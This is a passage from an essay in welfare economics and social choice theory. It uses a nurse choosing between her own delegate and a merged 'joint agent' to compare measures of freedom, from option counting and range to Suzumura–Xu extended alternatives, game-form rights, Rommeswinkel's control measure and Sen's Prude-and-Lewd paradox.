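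This result depends on reasonable people disagreeing. If the joint agent found a plan that they all preferred to any of Ana's five, the stricter count would be zero for her five and one for the new plan. By the simple count, adding that plan to her five would reduce her freedom from three to one, even though she had lost nothing. Sugden thinks this is partly right, because someone with one obviously superior option has little to think about. If so, a joint agent could leave Ana with less to decide by making her a very good offer.

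Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, study a related rule that can rank menus in a circle. They call an option essential if removing it would reduce freedom. To compare two menus, they pool the options and count how many of the essential ones each menu holds. One menu might hold three ordinary coastal jobs, another two city jobs, and a third a single superb coastal job that makes the ordinary coastal jobs pointless but not the city jobs. The first menu beats the second by three essential options to two, the second beats the third by two to one, and the third beats the first by one to nil. Puppe and Xu conclude that a ranking of freedom probably needs more information than this rule uses.

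Another problem, Costella observes, is that any list of reasonable preferences is open to dispute, and deriving the list from a person's deeper values requires knowledge that she may not have herself. Costella would return to the person's actual preferences and ask which options let her express what she cares about by choosing one and rejecting others. This approach fits Ana's wish to answer for her own life better than any count of options does, because she cannot express anything by accepting the only plan available.

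### Similarity, range and distance

Near-duplicates require a different change to the counting rule. In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu proposed sorting the options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, then counting the fewest groups needed to include every option. Under this rule, a red car and a blue car count as one option, while a train and a red car count as two. Ana's two coastal jobs form one group and each of her other plans forms its own, so she has four groups, compared with one for the joint agent's plan.

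The weakness of this measure is that it treats two options as either similar or not, with no degrees in between. In an example from van Hees, one menu has a blue train and a red bus, and another has the same train and a glass of red wine. The second menu is clearly more varied, but if we class all three options as dissimilar, both menus offer the same freedom.

Klemisch-Ahlert proposes measuring the range of a menu. Each option becomes a point in a space, and the range is the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the points and every straight line between them. A new option adds freedom only if it falls outside that region. When options differ in only one respect, such as hours of work, the range runs from the lowest value to the highest.

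Ana's plans range from 20 to 55 hours, and the joint agent has only one plan, at 36 hours, so by this measure she loses a lot by merging. But by the same measure she would lose nothing if her delegate deleted every plan except the village job and the manager's job, because the other three, including the seaside job she wants, lie between them.

Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this kind of result for free speech, arguing that the most extreme opinions people may express largely determine how free they are. Van Hees objects that a society which allowed only the extremes would then be as free as one that also allowed everything in between. It would even be freer than the many Western countries that allow almost any opinion but forbid those of the extreme right. Klemisch-Ahlert also considers combining range with counting, for instance by ranking menus with the same range by their number of options.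 The seaside job would then add some freedom, but only in comparisons between menus with the same range.

A more promising idea is to give an option more credit the further it is from those already on the menu. Van Hees shows how hard this is to do consistently. Suppose we measure an option's distance from a menu by its distance from the nearest option on that menu. Suppose also that when two menus offer equal freedom and we add the same option to both, the menu that was further from the new option then offers more freedom. Finally, suppose that if one menu already offers more freedom, it still does after we add the same option to both, as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other menu.

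Suppose four jobs differ only in their hours: 20, 30, 40 and 50. The menus {20} and {50} offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice. Adding 40 to both gives {20, 40} ≻ {40, 50}, because 40 is further from 20 than from 50. Adding 30, which is ten hours from the nearest option on each menu, then gives {20, 30, 40} ≻ {30, 40, 50}. But if 30 is added first, the result is {30, 50} ≻ {20, 30}, and adding 40 then gives {30, 40, 50} ≻ {20, 30, 40}, which contradicts the earlier ranking of the same two menus.

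Van Hees finds similar contradictions when he uses the distance to the furthest option. Averaging or adding up the distances to all the options avoids them, but new contradictions arise if we also require that near-duplicates add little. Other economists have found consistent measures of diversity by starting from weaker assumptions or from the attributes that options share. Still, agreeing that different plans should count for more than similar ones is not enough to settle how much choice Ana has.

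### When the joint agent offers more

So far the joint agent has offered a single plan. Suppose instead that it keeps Ana's five plans available, adds its own seaside plan, and finds two more, working as a ship's nurse for 60 hours a week and teaching nursing in a university town for 35. She may pick any of the eight. No reasonable person would rank either extra job first, and neither would Ana, whichever of her two possible tastes she has.

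| Measure | Ana's five plans | Joint agent, one plan | Joint agent, eight plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan at present tastes | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Expected value with uncertain tastes | 80 | 62.5 | 85 |
| Number of plans | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Plans some reasonable person would put first | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Groups of similar plans | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Range of weekly hours | 20 to 55 | 36 only | 20 to 60 |

Every measure except the best plan supports Ana's refusal when the joint agent offers one plan, but none does when it offers eight. With eight plans, the simple count of reasonable favourites is tied, and the stricter count favours the joint agent by three to two because its seaside plan displaces hers. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu have studied rules that rank menus by their best option and break ties by the number of options, or the reverse. These rules disagree when the joint agent offers one plan, but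 both favour merging when it offers eight.

Ana now has more plans to read, and Klemisch-Ahlert acknowledges that the effort of gathering information can make a smaller menu preferable. This is an objection to long menus, and it would apply equally if Ana's own delegate found the three extra plans.

These measures can favour merging because they ignore how the menu came about. Barberà and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man who cannot become a footballer, either because he has a physical disability or because the state bars Black players from football teams. The career is missing from his menu in both cases, so a measure based on the menu alone gives the same result, although many people would say that the ban takes away more of his freedom.

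Foster separates the process of choosing from the number of options. In his example, a graduate called Jill becomes a teacher, but her society may have already ruled out other careers, or an official may have made the choice for her. Foster treats these as defects in the process and measures opportunity assuming the process is sound.

Ana cannot make that assumption about the joint agent. It draws up her list while serving everyone else, and it could withdraw the village job next month because another family's need for the house outweighed hers in the weighted sum. Her own delegate also draws up her list and may lose the house to someone else, but it would not give the house away for another family's sake. If Ana objects to merging only because she would have fewer plans, eight plans should satisfy her. If she still refuses, she values control over the menu, which more plans will not give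 her.

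## Preferences over outcomes and the options they were chosen from

A merger would give Ana fewer plans to choose from but get her a better one, so she can't decide whether to merge just by measuring how much choice a menu offers. She has to compare combinations of a result and a menu. Suzumura and Xu (2000), in *Characterizations of Consequentialism and Non-consequentialism*, developed a theory of such comparisons and used it to distinguish four types of people. Only two of these types would refuse every plan that a joint agent could offer.

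### Ranking pairs

Suzumura and Xu call a pair (*x*, *A*) an extended alternative. It means choosing the outcome *x* from the menu *A*, so (*x*, {*x*}) means getting *x* when there is nothing else to choose. They assume that a person can rank all such pairs consistently. (*x*, *A*) ≿ (*y*, *B*) means that she considers choosing *x* from *A* at least as good as choosing *y* from *B*.

This gives a simple test for whether someone values choice for its own sake. She does if, for some outcome *x* and some menu *A*,

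(*x*, *A*) ≻ (*x*, {*x*})

Suppose Ana would rather pick the seaside job from her five plans than take it as her only option. She gets the same job either way, so the four plans she turns down must matter to her.

Kreps explains the desire for a larger menu by uncertainty about future tastes, but this can't account for Ana's preference here, because she gets the seaside job in both cases. But preferences over pairs of an outcome and a menu are harder to observe than preferences over menus. An experimenter can ask people to choose between two menus, but can't offer them "the seaside job, picked by you from these five", because they might pick something else. The ranking also includes pairs that Ana would never choose, such as picking the night shifts when all five plans are available. Much of the evidence would have to come from asking people about hypothetical cases.

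### Four types of people

Write *u*(*x*) for the worth of *x* to a person when it is her only option. As before, |*A*| is the number of options on *A*. Suzumura and Xu's four types are:

- **Extreme consequentialist.** Only the result matters: (*x*, *A*) ∼ (*x*, *B*) for all menus *A* and *B* that contain *x*.
- **Strong consequentialist.** The result comes first, and the menu breaks ties. If *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*), then (*x*, *A*) ≻ (*y*, *B*). If *u*(*x*) = *u*(*y*), then (*x*, *A*) ≿ (*y*, *B*) exactly when |*A*| ≥ |*B*|.
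- **Strong non-consequentialist.** The menu comes first, and the result breaks ties. If |*A*| > |*B*|, then (*x*, *A*) ≻ (*y*, *B*). If |*A*| = |*B*|, then (*x*, *A*) ≿ (*y*, *B*) exactly when *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*).
- **Extreme non-consequentialist.** Only the number of options matters: (*x*, *A*) ≿ (*y*, *B*) exactly when |*A*| ≥ |*B*|.

Everyone except the extreme consequentialist passes the test for intrinsic value. Suzumura and Xu associate the extreme non-consequentialist with the slogan "Give me liberty, or give me death".

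A merger that offers a single plan replaces (*x*, *A*), where *A* has at least two options, with (*y*, {*y*}). The extreme consequentialist ignores the lost options and accepts if *y* is better than *x*. The strong consequentialist also accepts if *y* is better, but refuses if the two are equally good, because *A* has more options than {*y*}. Both non-consequentialists refuse however good *y* is, because *A* has more than one option.

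The table shows how Ana would respond to four offers if she belonged to each type. At present she chooses from five plans and picks one worth 70.

| The joint agent offers | Extreme consequentialist | Strong consequentialist | Strong non-consequentialist | Extreme non-consequentialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, worth 80 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| One plan, worth 70 | Indifferent | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
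| Five plans, the best worth 80 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Indifferent |
| Eight plans, the best worth 30 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |

The strong consequentialist values choice for its own sake, but she would give up any number of options for a plan worth 70.01. The first premise of the case for refusing is that some people value deciding for its own sake. Even if that is true, those people might still give up deciding for a slight improvement.

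Only the two non-consequentialists would refuse a single plan whatever the joint agent delivers. But they would also leave their own delegate for eight jobs they hated, because they would then have eight options instead of five. Someone who wants to run her own life is unlikely to share that preference.

### What each type has to believe

Suzumura and Xu derive the four types from axioms, which show more exactly what a person must accept to belong to each. All four types satisfy two of them:

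1. Independence, as in the counting theorem but for pairs: if *z* is on neither menu, then (*x*, *A*) ≿ (*y*, *B*) exactly when (*x*, *A* ∪ {*z*}) ≿ (*y*, *B* ∪ {*z*}).
2. Simple indifference: (*x*, {*x*, *y*}) ∼ (*x*, {*x*, *z*}). If a person picks *x* from two options, it makes no difference what the other option was.

Together these conditions imply that once the result is fixed, only the number of options can matter. By simple indifference, (*x*, {*x*, *b*}) ∼ (*x*, {*x*, *c*}), and adding *a* to both menus gives (*x*, {*x*, *a*, *b*}) ∼ (*x*, {*x*, *a*, *c*}). Repeating this step swaps the other rejected options one at a time, as in the proof of the counting theorem. The same problem with near-duplicates follows, since adding one has the same effect as adding a very different option.

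In their 2006 survey, Suzumura and Xu show that these two axioms also allow only three attitudes to extra options for any given result. If Ana would rather pick the seaside job from two plans than have it as her only plan, she must also prefer picking it from three plans to picking it from two, from four to three, and so on. If she is indifferent in that first comparison, she must be indifferent in all of them. If she would rather have it as her only plan, she must always prefer the shorter list.

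Further axioms separate the types:

- The extreme consequentialist satisfies local indifference: for every *x* there is at least one larger menu from which choosing *x* is no better and no worse than having it alone. One such menu is enough, because the two shared axioms extend the indifference to all the others.
- The strong consequentialist satisfies local strict monotonicity, which means that she passes the test for intrinsic value for every *x*. She also satisfies robustness: if *x* alone is better than *y* alone, and (*x*, *A*) ≻ (*y*, *B*), then adding an option to *B* does not reverse the ranking. Repeating this step shows that no number of extra options can make up for a worse result.
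- The extreme non-consequentialist satisfies local strict monotonicity and indifference between no-choice situations: (*x*, {*x*}) ∼ (*y*, {*y*}) for all *x* and *y*. If she has only one option, she doesn't care what it is.
- The strong non-consequentialist satisfies simple preference for opportunities: (*x*, {*x*, *y*}) ≻ (*y*, {*y*}) whenever *x* and *y* are different.

The last axiom is more demanding than it looks, because it requires a preference for two options over one even when the option chosen, *x*, is much worse than the alternative, *y*. Suppose *x* is the night shifts in the capital, worth 30 to Ana, and *y* is the joint agent's plan, worth 80. She would have to prefer picking the night shifts when the plan is also available to having the plan as her only option. Both non-consequentialists are committed to this preference, which is a lot to accept in order to be able to refuse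 every plan on principle.

### Trading options against results

Suzumura and Xu accept that their four types are extreme, and in 2003 they extended the theory to people who trade off results against options. They kept the two shared axioms and added simple monotonicity, which says that choosing *x* from a menu is never worse than choosing *x* from a subset of that menu. If there are finitely many outcomes, a ranking satisfies all three axioms exactly when some function *f*(*u*(*x*), |*A*|) represents it, where *u*(*x*) is the value of the result and |*A*| is the number of options on the menu. This function never falls when the result improves or the menu grows, and adding the same number of options to two menus never changes which pair of result and menu ranks higher.

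The simplest function that trades the two off is

*V*(*x*, *A*) = *u*(*x*) + *a*(|*A*| − 1)

where *a* is the worth of each option beyond the first. Ana's present position is worth 70 + 4*a*, because she picks the seaside job and turns down four other plans. The joint agent's single plan is worth 80. She should refuse if 70 + 4*a* is more than 80, which means that *a* must be more than 2.5.

If *a* is 5, Ana's present position is worth 90, so she refuses a plan worth 80 but accepts one worth 100. Under the second plan, her outcome improves by 30 and she loses options worth 20, which leaves her better off by 10. A person who trades off outcomes against options therefore still loses something by merging, but she accepts the merger if her outcome improves enough to make up for the loss.

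The formula also gives the values of *a* at which Ana behaves like one of the extreme types. Ana's five plans and the joint agent's plan are worth 30, 50, 60, 68, 70 and 80. The two closest values differ by 2, and a menu of all six plans has five more options than a menu of one. If *a* is less than 0.4, the extra options can never outweigh the smallest improvement, and Ana behaves like a strong consequentialist. The largest difference, between the night shifts and the joint agent's plan, is 50. She behaves like a strong non-consequentialist only if *a* is more than 50, so that one extra option, however bad, outweighs any improvement among these plans. Even with *a* at exactly 50, she would give up her five plans if the joint agent found one worth more than 270.

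Independence requires every extra option to be worth the same, which may seem unrealistic. Ana would probably mind losing her last alternative much more than going from five plans to four. But suppose the second option on a menu adds 6 and the third adds only 3. A plan worth 70, picked from two, then totals 76, which is more than a plan worth 75 with no alternative. If we add the same new option to both menus, the totals become 79 and 81, and the ranking reverses. Anyone who finds diminishing values more natural therefore has to give up Independence. Ana's decision about the merger would still take the same form, since she should refuse if her four extra plans are worth more than 10 altogether.

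If the value of having options can be traded off against other goods, the joint agent could also take it into account. In *On the informational basis of social choice*, Iwata defines each person's well-being over pairs of an outcome and the menu of options it was chosen from. A joint agent could in principle maximise a weighted sum of utilities defined this way.

### Options that carry information

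Independence has a more serious problem, which Suzumura and Xu illustrate with an example from Sen. Someone you don't know well invites you to tea, and you would rather accept than go home. Then he offers you a choice of tea or some heroin and cocaine. You don't want the drugs, and you now prefer going home to having tea because of what you learned about him from the offer. Independence implies that adding the drugs to the menu should not have changed how you rank tea and going home.

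We could keep the axiom by treating tea with a possible drug dealer as a different outcome from tea with a pleasant acquaintance. That seems reasonable here, because what you learned about him would still matter if he withdrew the offer. But learning from the options could also make the test for intrinsic value misleading. Ana may prefer picking the seaside job from five plans only because seeing the other four reassures her that it is a good one. She would then value the menu only as information, and would stop caring about it if she already knew how good the job was. The test is reliable only if the other options give her no new information about the one she picks.

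Extra options could also make a joint agent's offer less attractive. Suppose one of its eight plans gives Ana a post at a better hospital by getting the nurse who now holds it dismissed. She wouldn't take that plan, but she would learn how the joint agent is prepared to treat people, and might trust its seaside plan less. The formula counts the eighth plan as a benefit to her, even though she would be happier without it.

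### People who would rather not choose

The trade-off theory assumes that extra options never make things worse, and none of the four types objects to them, but some people do. In *On Attitudes to Choice*, Le Lec and Tarroux (2020) had experimental subjects put a value on menus of different sizes and contents. The subjects valued a menu significantly less than their favourite option on it.

In Ana's formula this would mean a negative *a*. If *a* is −1, her present position is worth 66, and she gains 14 instead of 10 by accepting the plan worth 80. Merging would then relieve her of a burden. The theory can allow for such a person by dropping simple monotonicity, since Independence and simple indifference also allow someone to always prefer the shorter list.

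A negative *a* would not show whether Ana dislikes deciding itself or only the work involved. Suzumura and Xu explicitly leave out the burden of making decisions. If she is tired of reading long plans, her own delegate could send her shorter ones, and she might go back to wanting all five. If she instead dislikes being responsible for how her life turns out, shorter plans won't help, but a joint agent that decides for her might.

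It may also be a mistake to give each person only one value of *a*. *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, another experimental study, reports that people's attitudes to choosing vary between menus, depending on their preferences among the options. Its main hypothesis was that people respond differently when they cannot compare the options, and that their response also depends on when they become able to compare them. Ana might enjoy choosing between two seaside towns and dread choosing between a career and a village where she would have time for her family. Simple indifference rules out such a difference when she ends up with the same plan, and the theory assumes that she can compare everything.

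### Who made the choice

Suzumura and Xu's own counterexample to simple indifference points to another gap in the theory. A traveller who has to take a particular car may not mind if the alternative was an identical car, but may mind very much if it was a comfortable train. Suzumura and Xu describe her as "forced to choose" the car. Yet (*x*, *A*) was supposed to mean that she chose *x* herself, and the notation doesn't distinguish choosing *x* from being forced to take it.

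The difference matters in a bargaining experiment discussed in the 2006 survey. One player picks a rule for dividing money, and the other then decides how much money to divide. Suppose the rule gives the first player 80 per cent and the second player puts in 10, so they receive 8 and 2. The second player objects more to this rule if the first could have picked an even split than if no other rule was available. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but the larger menu makes them less acceptable to the second player because someone else chose from it.

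A joint agent would choose Ana's plan from an enormous number of possibilities, including some that would suit her better and other people worse. If we counted all of those as her menu, the merger would appear to give her a great deal of choice. To avoid this, we can count only the options that Ana could take by her own decision, as the calculations above do when they describe the merger as (*y*, {*y*}). But then the pair is the same whether the joint agent assigned her the only job she can have or she lives on an island with only one job, even though she might resent only the assignment.

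In the collection of papers *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, Suzumura (2007) suggests ranking outcomes together with the procedures that produce them. In one example, a father cuts a cake into three equal pieces and tells each of his three children to take one or leave it. Alternatively, he lets the children discuss what would be fair, and they agree on three equal pieces. Each child gets the same amount of cake either way, but the children help decide only in the second case. Suzumura traces the approach to Kenneth Arrow.

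We can allow for Sen's point that people may care who does the choosing by adding a term to Ana's formula:

*V* = *u*(*x*) + *a*(|*A*| − 1) + *d*

where *d* counts only if she makes the choice herself. She should now refuse the joint agent's single plan if 4*a* + *d* is more than 10, which is possible even if the number of options means nothing to her.

If the joint agent gives her eight plans and lets her pick, she gets *d* whether she uses it or her own delegate. The joint agent's offer is then worth 80 + 7*a* + *d* and her delegate's is worth 70 + 4*a* + *d*, so she should accept the joint agent's offer unless she dislikes having more options. Neither *a* nor *d* measures her control over which plans are on the list.

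## Having control when other people also affect the outcome

So far, Ana could have anything on her menus just by picking it. In practice, she applies for a job, and whether she gets it depends on who else applies. Suppose another nurse, Carl, may want the seaside job too. He has more experience, so if they both apply, he gets it and Ana has to take the village job, which nobody else wants.

| | Carl stays where he is | Carl applies for the seaside job |
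|---|---|---|
| Ana applies for the seaside job | Ana gets the seaside job | Ana gets the village job |
| Ana applies for the village job | Ana gets the village job | Ana gets the village job |

Ana's menu has two jobs if Carl stays where he is and one if he applies. She may have to act before she knows which he will do. Bervoets (2009) observes in *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* that when people interact, an option leads only to a set of possible outcomes, and other people's choices determine which of them occurs. According to *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel 2021), Pattanaik showed in 1994 that menus fail even for a simple economy in which people exchange goods. What each person can afford depends on prices, and prices depend on what everybody wants.

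### Rights as permitted actions

The table above is a game form. A game form specifies the players, each player's strategies, the possible outcomes, and which outcome each combination of strategies produces, but not what the players want.

*Individual Rights Revisited* (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992) proposes describing a right as the strategies a person may use, together with other people's obligation to avoid certain strategies of their own. In one of its examples, a host may invite a guest to a party or not, and an invited guest may go or stay at home. Nobody may force their way in with a gun. We can describe both people's rights completely without knowing whether either of them likes parties.

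The proposal was a response to Sen, who had tied rights to preferences over outcomes. He considered pairs of complete descriptions of society that differ only in one person's private affairs. On his formulation, that person has a right only if, for at least one such pair, society never chooses the description she likes less when the other is available.

Gaertner and his co-authors test this on two people who each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants to match and the non-conformist wants to differ. Neither knows what the other will wear, so each avoids his own worst outcome. The conformist's worst outcome is wearing white while the other wears blue, so he wears blue. The non-conformist's is both wearing blue, so he wears white. The conformist would have preferred both to wear white, which differs from the actual outcome only in his own shirt. If Sen's condition covers this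 pair of outcomes, society has violated the conformist's right, although he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered. If the condition covers every pair of outcomes that differ only in one person's shirt, all four possible outcomes violate somebody's right.

Permitted actions fit this case much better, but they do not capture everything. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, point out that an employer may dismiss people for many reasons but not because of their religion. Whether a dismissal is permitted therefore depends on the employer's motive, which a game form does not represent. Similarly, a joint agent might let Ana pick any plan she liked and then give her worse shifts because her choice had made things harder for other people. Gaertner and his co-authors also set aside the question of how a society decides which strategies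 to permit. Sen replied that answering it would require considering outcomes again, which seems right, since we forbid guns at parties largely because of the harm they can do.

### Deciding and being lucky

Suppose that Ana wants the village job. If Carl applies for the seaside job, she gets the village job whichever one she applies for, so she is lucky. If Carl stays where he is and she gets the village job because she applied for it, she is decisive, since a different choice would have changed the result.

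A condition that refers only to preferences and outcomes cannot distinguish having control from getting what one prefers. Gaertner and colleagues credit Sen himself with noticing this, and give the example of someone who would always choose vegetarian food. If somebody else serves him vegetarian food and gives him no choice, he still gets what he prefers, but the lack of choice seems to make a difference to his rights.

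If a joint agent works out Ana's favourite plan and hands it to her, she is in the same position as this diner. She may have effective freedom in Sen's sense, but she is not decisive.

Sometimes somebody else has to choose. A Hindu may have a right to cremation according to Hindu rites, but he cannot arrange it after his death. Gaertner and his co-authors therefore allow another agent to act as the person would have chosen if he could. This supports using a joint agent only where people cannot decide for themselves, and Ana can decide for herself. Following someone's wishes is also not always enough to respect a right. In another of their examples, a man longs for martyrdom and wants the government to execute him for being a Hindu. The government would violate his rights if it did, even if it acted out of deference to his wishes.

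### Measuring influence

Two economists have tried to extend the earlier measures from menus to game forms. One of them, Bervoets, counts how many different outcomes each of a person's strategies could lead to. The CardMin rule scores a game form by the count for her most predictable strategy, and CardMax scores it by the count for her least predictable one. Lower scores are better. Ana's application for the seaside job could end in two ways and her application for the village job in only one, so her game form scores 1 by CardMin and 2 by CardMax. A joint agent that assigns her a single plan scores 1 by both, which is the best possible score. Bervoets presents these as measures of predictability, which matters to freedom but is only part of it, because a person who decides nothing can still have a perfectly predictable life.

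Rommeswinkel comes closer to measuring control, by asking how much a person's strategy tells us about her outcome. The measure is

*F* = Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₓ *p*(*x*|*s*) log₂ [*p*(*x*|*s*) / *p*(*x*)]

where *p*(*s*) is the probability that she uses strategy *s*, *p*(*x*|*s*) is the probability of outcome *x* if she does, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of *x* overall. Information theorists call this quantity mutual information. (Rommeswinkel uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.) If Ana is equally likely to apply for either job, *F* is 1 when Carl never applies, 0.31 when he applies half the time, and 0 when he always does. If she had full control and were equally likely to pick any option, *F* would be the logarithm of the number of options, so it would rank menus exactly as counting does.

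The measure distinguishes control from luck. If a random draw with the same probabilities replaces Ana's decision, every outcome remains as likely as before, but *F* falls to zero. Rommeswinkel adds a multiple of *F* to the expected value of the outcomes, so a policy maker can care about both control and outcomes.

The main illustration is a bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. When a driver told a black passenger to give up her seat, she could yield or refuse, so she had two options by a simple count. But the few women who refused were arrested, whereas a white passenger who refused kept the seat. Much of the outcome depended on race when it should have depended on the passenger's own choice, and this lowers *F*.

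*F* depends on how people actually behave, so options that nobody uses do not count. If Ana is certain to apply for the seaside job, *F* is zero even if Carl never applies and nobody could stop her from going to the village instead. Similarly, the food in her kitchen adds nothing to *F* for someone who fasts every Friday without fail. Rommeswinkel reduces this difficulty by measuring the freedom that an institution offers to everyone in a given role. This helps because nurses in general have varied plans, even if Ana is predictable.

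The measure's result also depends on what we count as a strategy. When Rommeswinkel applies the measure to taxation, he treats each person's tastes as her strategy. On that reading, a joint agent that responded reliably to Ana's tastes would give her as much freedom as choosing for herself would. The measure supports her refusal only if we count only her own actions as her strategy.

### One book and two readers

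In Ana's case, other people get in the way because they want the same things. They may also have opinions about how she lives, and then there is a direct conflict between letting people decide and giving them what they want. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for making social choices can do all of the following:

- work for every possible combination of preferences;
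- never choose an outcome when everyone prefers another that is available (the Pareto principle);
- give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather Prude had to read it.

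| | Worth to Prude | Worth to Lewd | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Lewd reads | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nobody reads | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose each man decides whether he himself reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so he doesn't. Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so he does. Yet both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd.

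A joint agent with equal weights makes Prude read, which scores 5. If Prude's weight is *θ*₁ and Lewd's is *θ*₂, "Prude reads" scores 2*θ*₁ + 3*θ*₂ and "Lewd reads" scores *θ*₁ + 2*θ*₂. "Prude reads" therefore scores higher by *θ*₁ + *θ*₂ whenever the weights are positive. If Prude's weight is more than twice Lewd's, the joint agent lets nobody read. No positive weights make it choose "Lewd reads", the outcome that the two would reach by deciding for themselves.

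As promised, the joint agent with equal weights leaves each man better off by 1, measured by his own preferences, than a separate delegate would have. But both men gain because the joint agent overrides what each would have decided about his own reading.

The example looks a little contrived because there is only one copy of the book. Pattanaik and Xu object that somebody has to allocate it between two people, so each is hardly deciding privately. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) likewise notes that the two decisions are not independent. Adding a second copy removes the objection, but the conflict remains. Suppose Lewd's ranking, from best to worst, is that both read, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, nobody reads. Prude's is that nobody reads, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, both read. Lewd will read whatever Prude does, and Prude will not read whatever Lewd does, so only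 Lewd reads, even though both would prefer that only Prude did.

Suzumura used preferences of exactly this pattern in 1980 to extend an impossibility theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. They form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself and both end up worse off. Describing rights as permitted actions does not remove the conflict either. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) worked out which game forms produce it in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that a version of the same paradox can arise for Pettit's stricter idea of freedom, which rules out depending on anyone's favour.

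If nobody cared what anyone else read, there would be no conflict. A weighted sum follows one person's preference wherever everyone else is indifferent, a property that *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) calls "Liberalism". But when a joint agent serves billions of people, someone else will usually mind what Ana does. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, also rejected a liberty that holds only when nobody objects.

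### Waiving the right

Gibbard replied in 1974 that people may give up their rights, which are theirs "to use or bargain away". Prude has a right not to read the book. If he uses it, nobody is reading, so Lewd will use his own right to read it. Prude likes that result less than reading the book himself. Under Gibbard's rule, a person waives a right when using it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to a result that leaves him no better off. So Prude waives his right and reads the book. Gibbard proved that rights that can be waived in this way are compatible with the Pareto principle for all possible preferences.

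The result no longer holds after a seemingly sensible correction to the condition for waiving a right. Jerry Kelly suggested that a person should waive a right only if using it would leave him worse off, not if it would merely leave him no better off. Suzumura proved that, under this condition, no rule can respect everyone's unwaived rights for all possible preferences, even if it ignores the Pareto principle.

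Using Gibbard's reply to defend a merger raises another difficulty. The rule works out from Prude's preferences that he ought to waive his right, and treats it as waived even if he says and does nothing. That may be a good prediction of what a sensible Prude would agree to, but he has not actually agreed. If Ana objects to a joint agent that infers which job she would pick, she has the same reason to object to one that infers which rights she would give up.

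### Leaving out opinions about other people's lives

Sen preferred to restrict the Pareto principle, because a person may want something without wanting that preference to count. Lewd, for example, may enjoy the thought of Prude reading the book and still think that what Prude reads is none of his business. In a 1976 proposal, Sen defined a liberal as someone who wants his preferences to count only as far as they are compatible with other people's preferences about their own private matters. Suzumura, who restated the proposal in 1978, stresses that such a person never has to drop preferences about his own life.

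In the example, the two men's preferences about their own reading rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads" and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". A liberal Lewd therefore stops asking that his preference for Prude to read instead of him be counted. The preferences that still count no longer agree that Prude should read, so Lewd may keep the book. Sen proved that one liberal is enough to make rights compatible with this restricted principle, provided the rights do not already conflict with each other, as they did with the shirts.

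A joint agent could apply the same idea. Suppose it gives Prude 1 for not reading and 0 for reading, gives Lewd 1 for reading and 0 for not reading, and ignores everything else they want. "Lewd reads" then scores *θ*₁ + *θ*₂, "nobody reads" scores *θ*₁, and "Prude reads" scores 0. For any positive weights, the joint agent picks "Lewd reads", which is the outcome the two would reach by themselves. It has to filter both men's preferences, though. If it filters only Lewd's and uses equal weights, the scores are 2 for Prude reading, 2 for Lewd reading and 3 for nobody reading, so Lewd doesn't get to read the book.

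This seems to me the most useful reply, but it weakens the argument for merging. By their full preferences, both men would be better off if Prude read the book, so the joint agent could now choose an outcome when everyone prefers another. Somebody also has to decide which matters are private, and a builder could write protections for them into the terms of a merger. Filtering secures only the outcome, so Lewd would get the book without being decisive.

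### Holding people to the deal

Prude and Lewd could also make a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. In G. A. Cohen's retelling, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the two agree that Prude alone will read it. But *A Model for the Capability Approach* describes the same outcome as one in which Prude is forced to read it. Both descriptions can be accurate at different times, because Prude might agree gladly at first and later have to be made to read the book.

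In later writings Sen doubted that anyone could enforce such a contract decently. Both parties would have good reason to break it, Prude by leaving the book shut and Lewd by reading it in secret. Somebody would have to watch them at home and check that Prude was reading and not just turning the pages. Sen found it odd to defend such surveillance in the name of liberty. He also questioned whether the two would want the contract if they cared about living and letting live.

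A joint agent would solve half of this problem. If it controls the book, it can keep the book from Lewd without watching him. But it cannot do Prude's reading for him. To get the outcome worth 5, it would have to persuade, pressure or supervise him. People often want others to do things that a joint agent cannot do for them, such as pray, give up smoking or visit their mothers. Dai's argument that merging saves the resources otherwise spent on enforcement applies well to money and machines, but much less well to what people must do in person.

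### Whether agreeing to merge is an exercise of the right

Defenders of merging are right that a voluntary merger does not violate Ana's rights. She is free to refuse, and if she joins, she has exercised her right to decide. But exercising that right does not guarantee that she keeps the control she had before. Robert Nozick held that a free society would even allow people to sell themselves into slavery. On that view, a person who did so would be a slave despite having exercised a right.

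On Rommeswinkel's measure, the freedom in a sequence of decisions is the freedom in the opening decision plus the average of what remains on each path, as long as the paths lead to different outcomes. Suppose that Ana is equally likely to accept or refuse a merger, and that *F* is 0.31 afterwards if she keeps her delegate and 0 if she merges. Her total is then 1 for the opening decision plus ½ × 0.31 + ½ × 0, or about 1.16, compared with 0.31 if nobody had offered her a merger. Being able to merge gives her more freedom, but if she accepts, all of it lies in that one decision and she makes none of the later ones.

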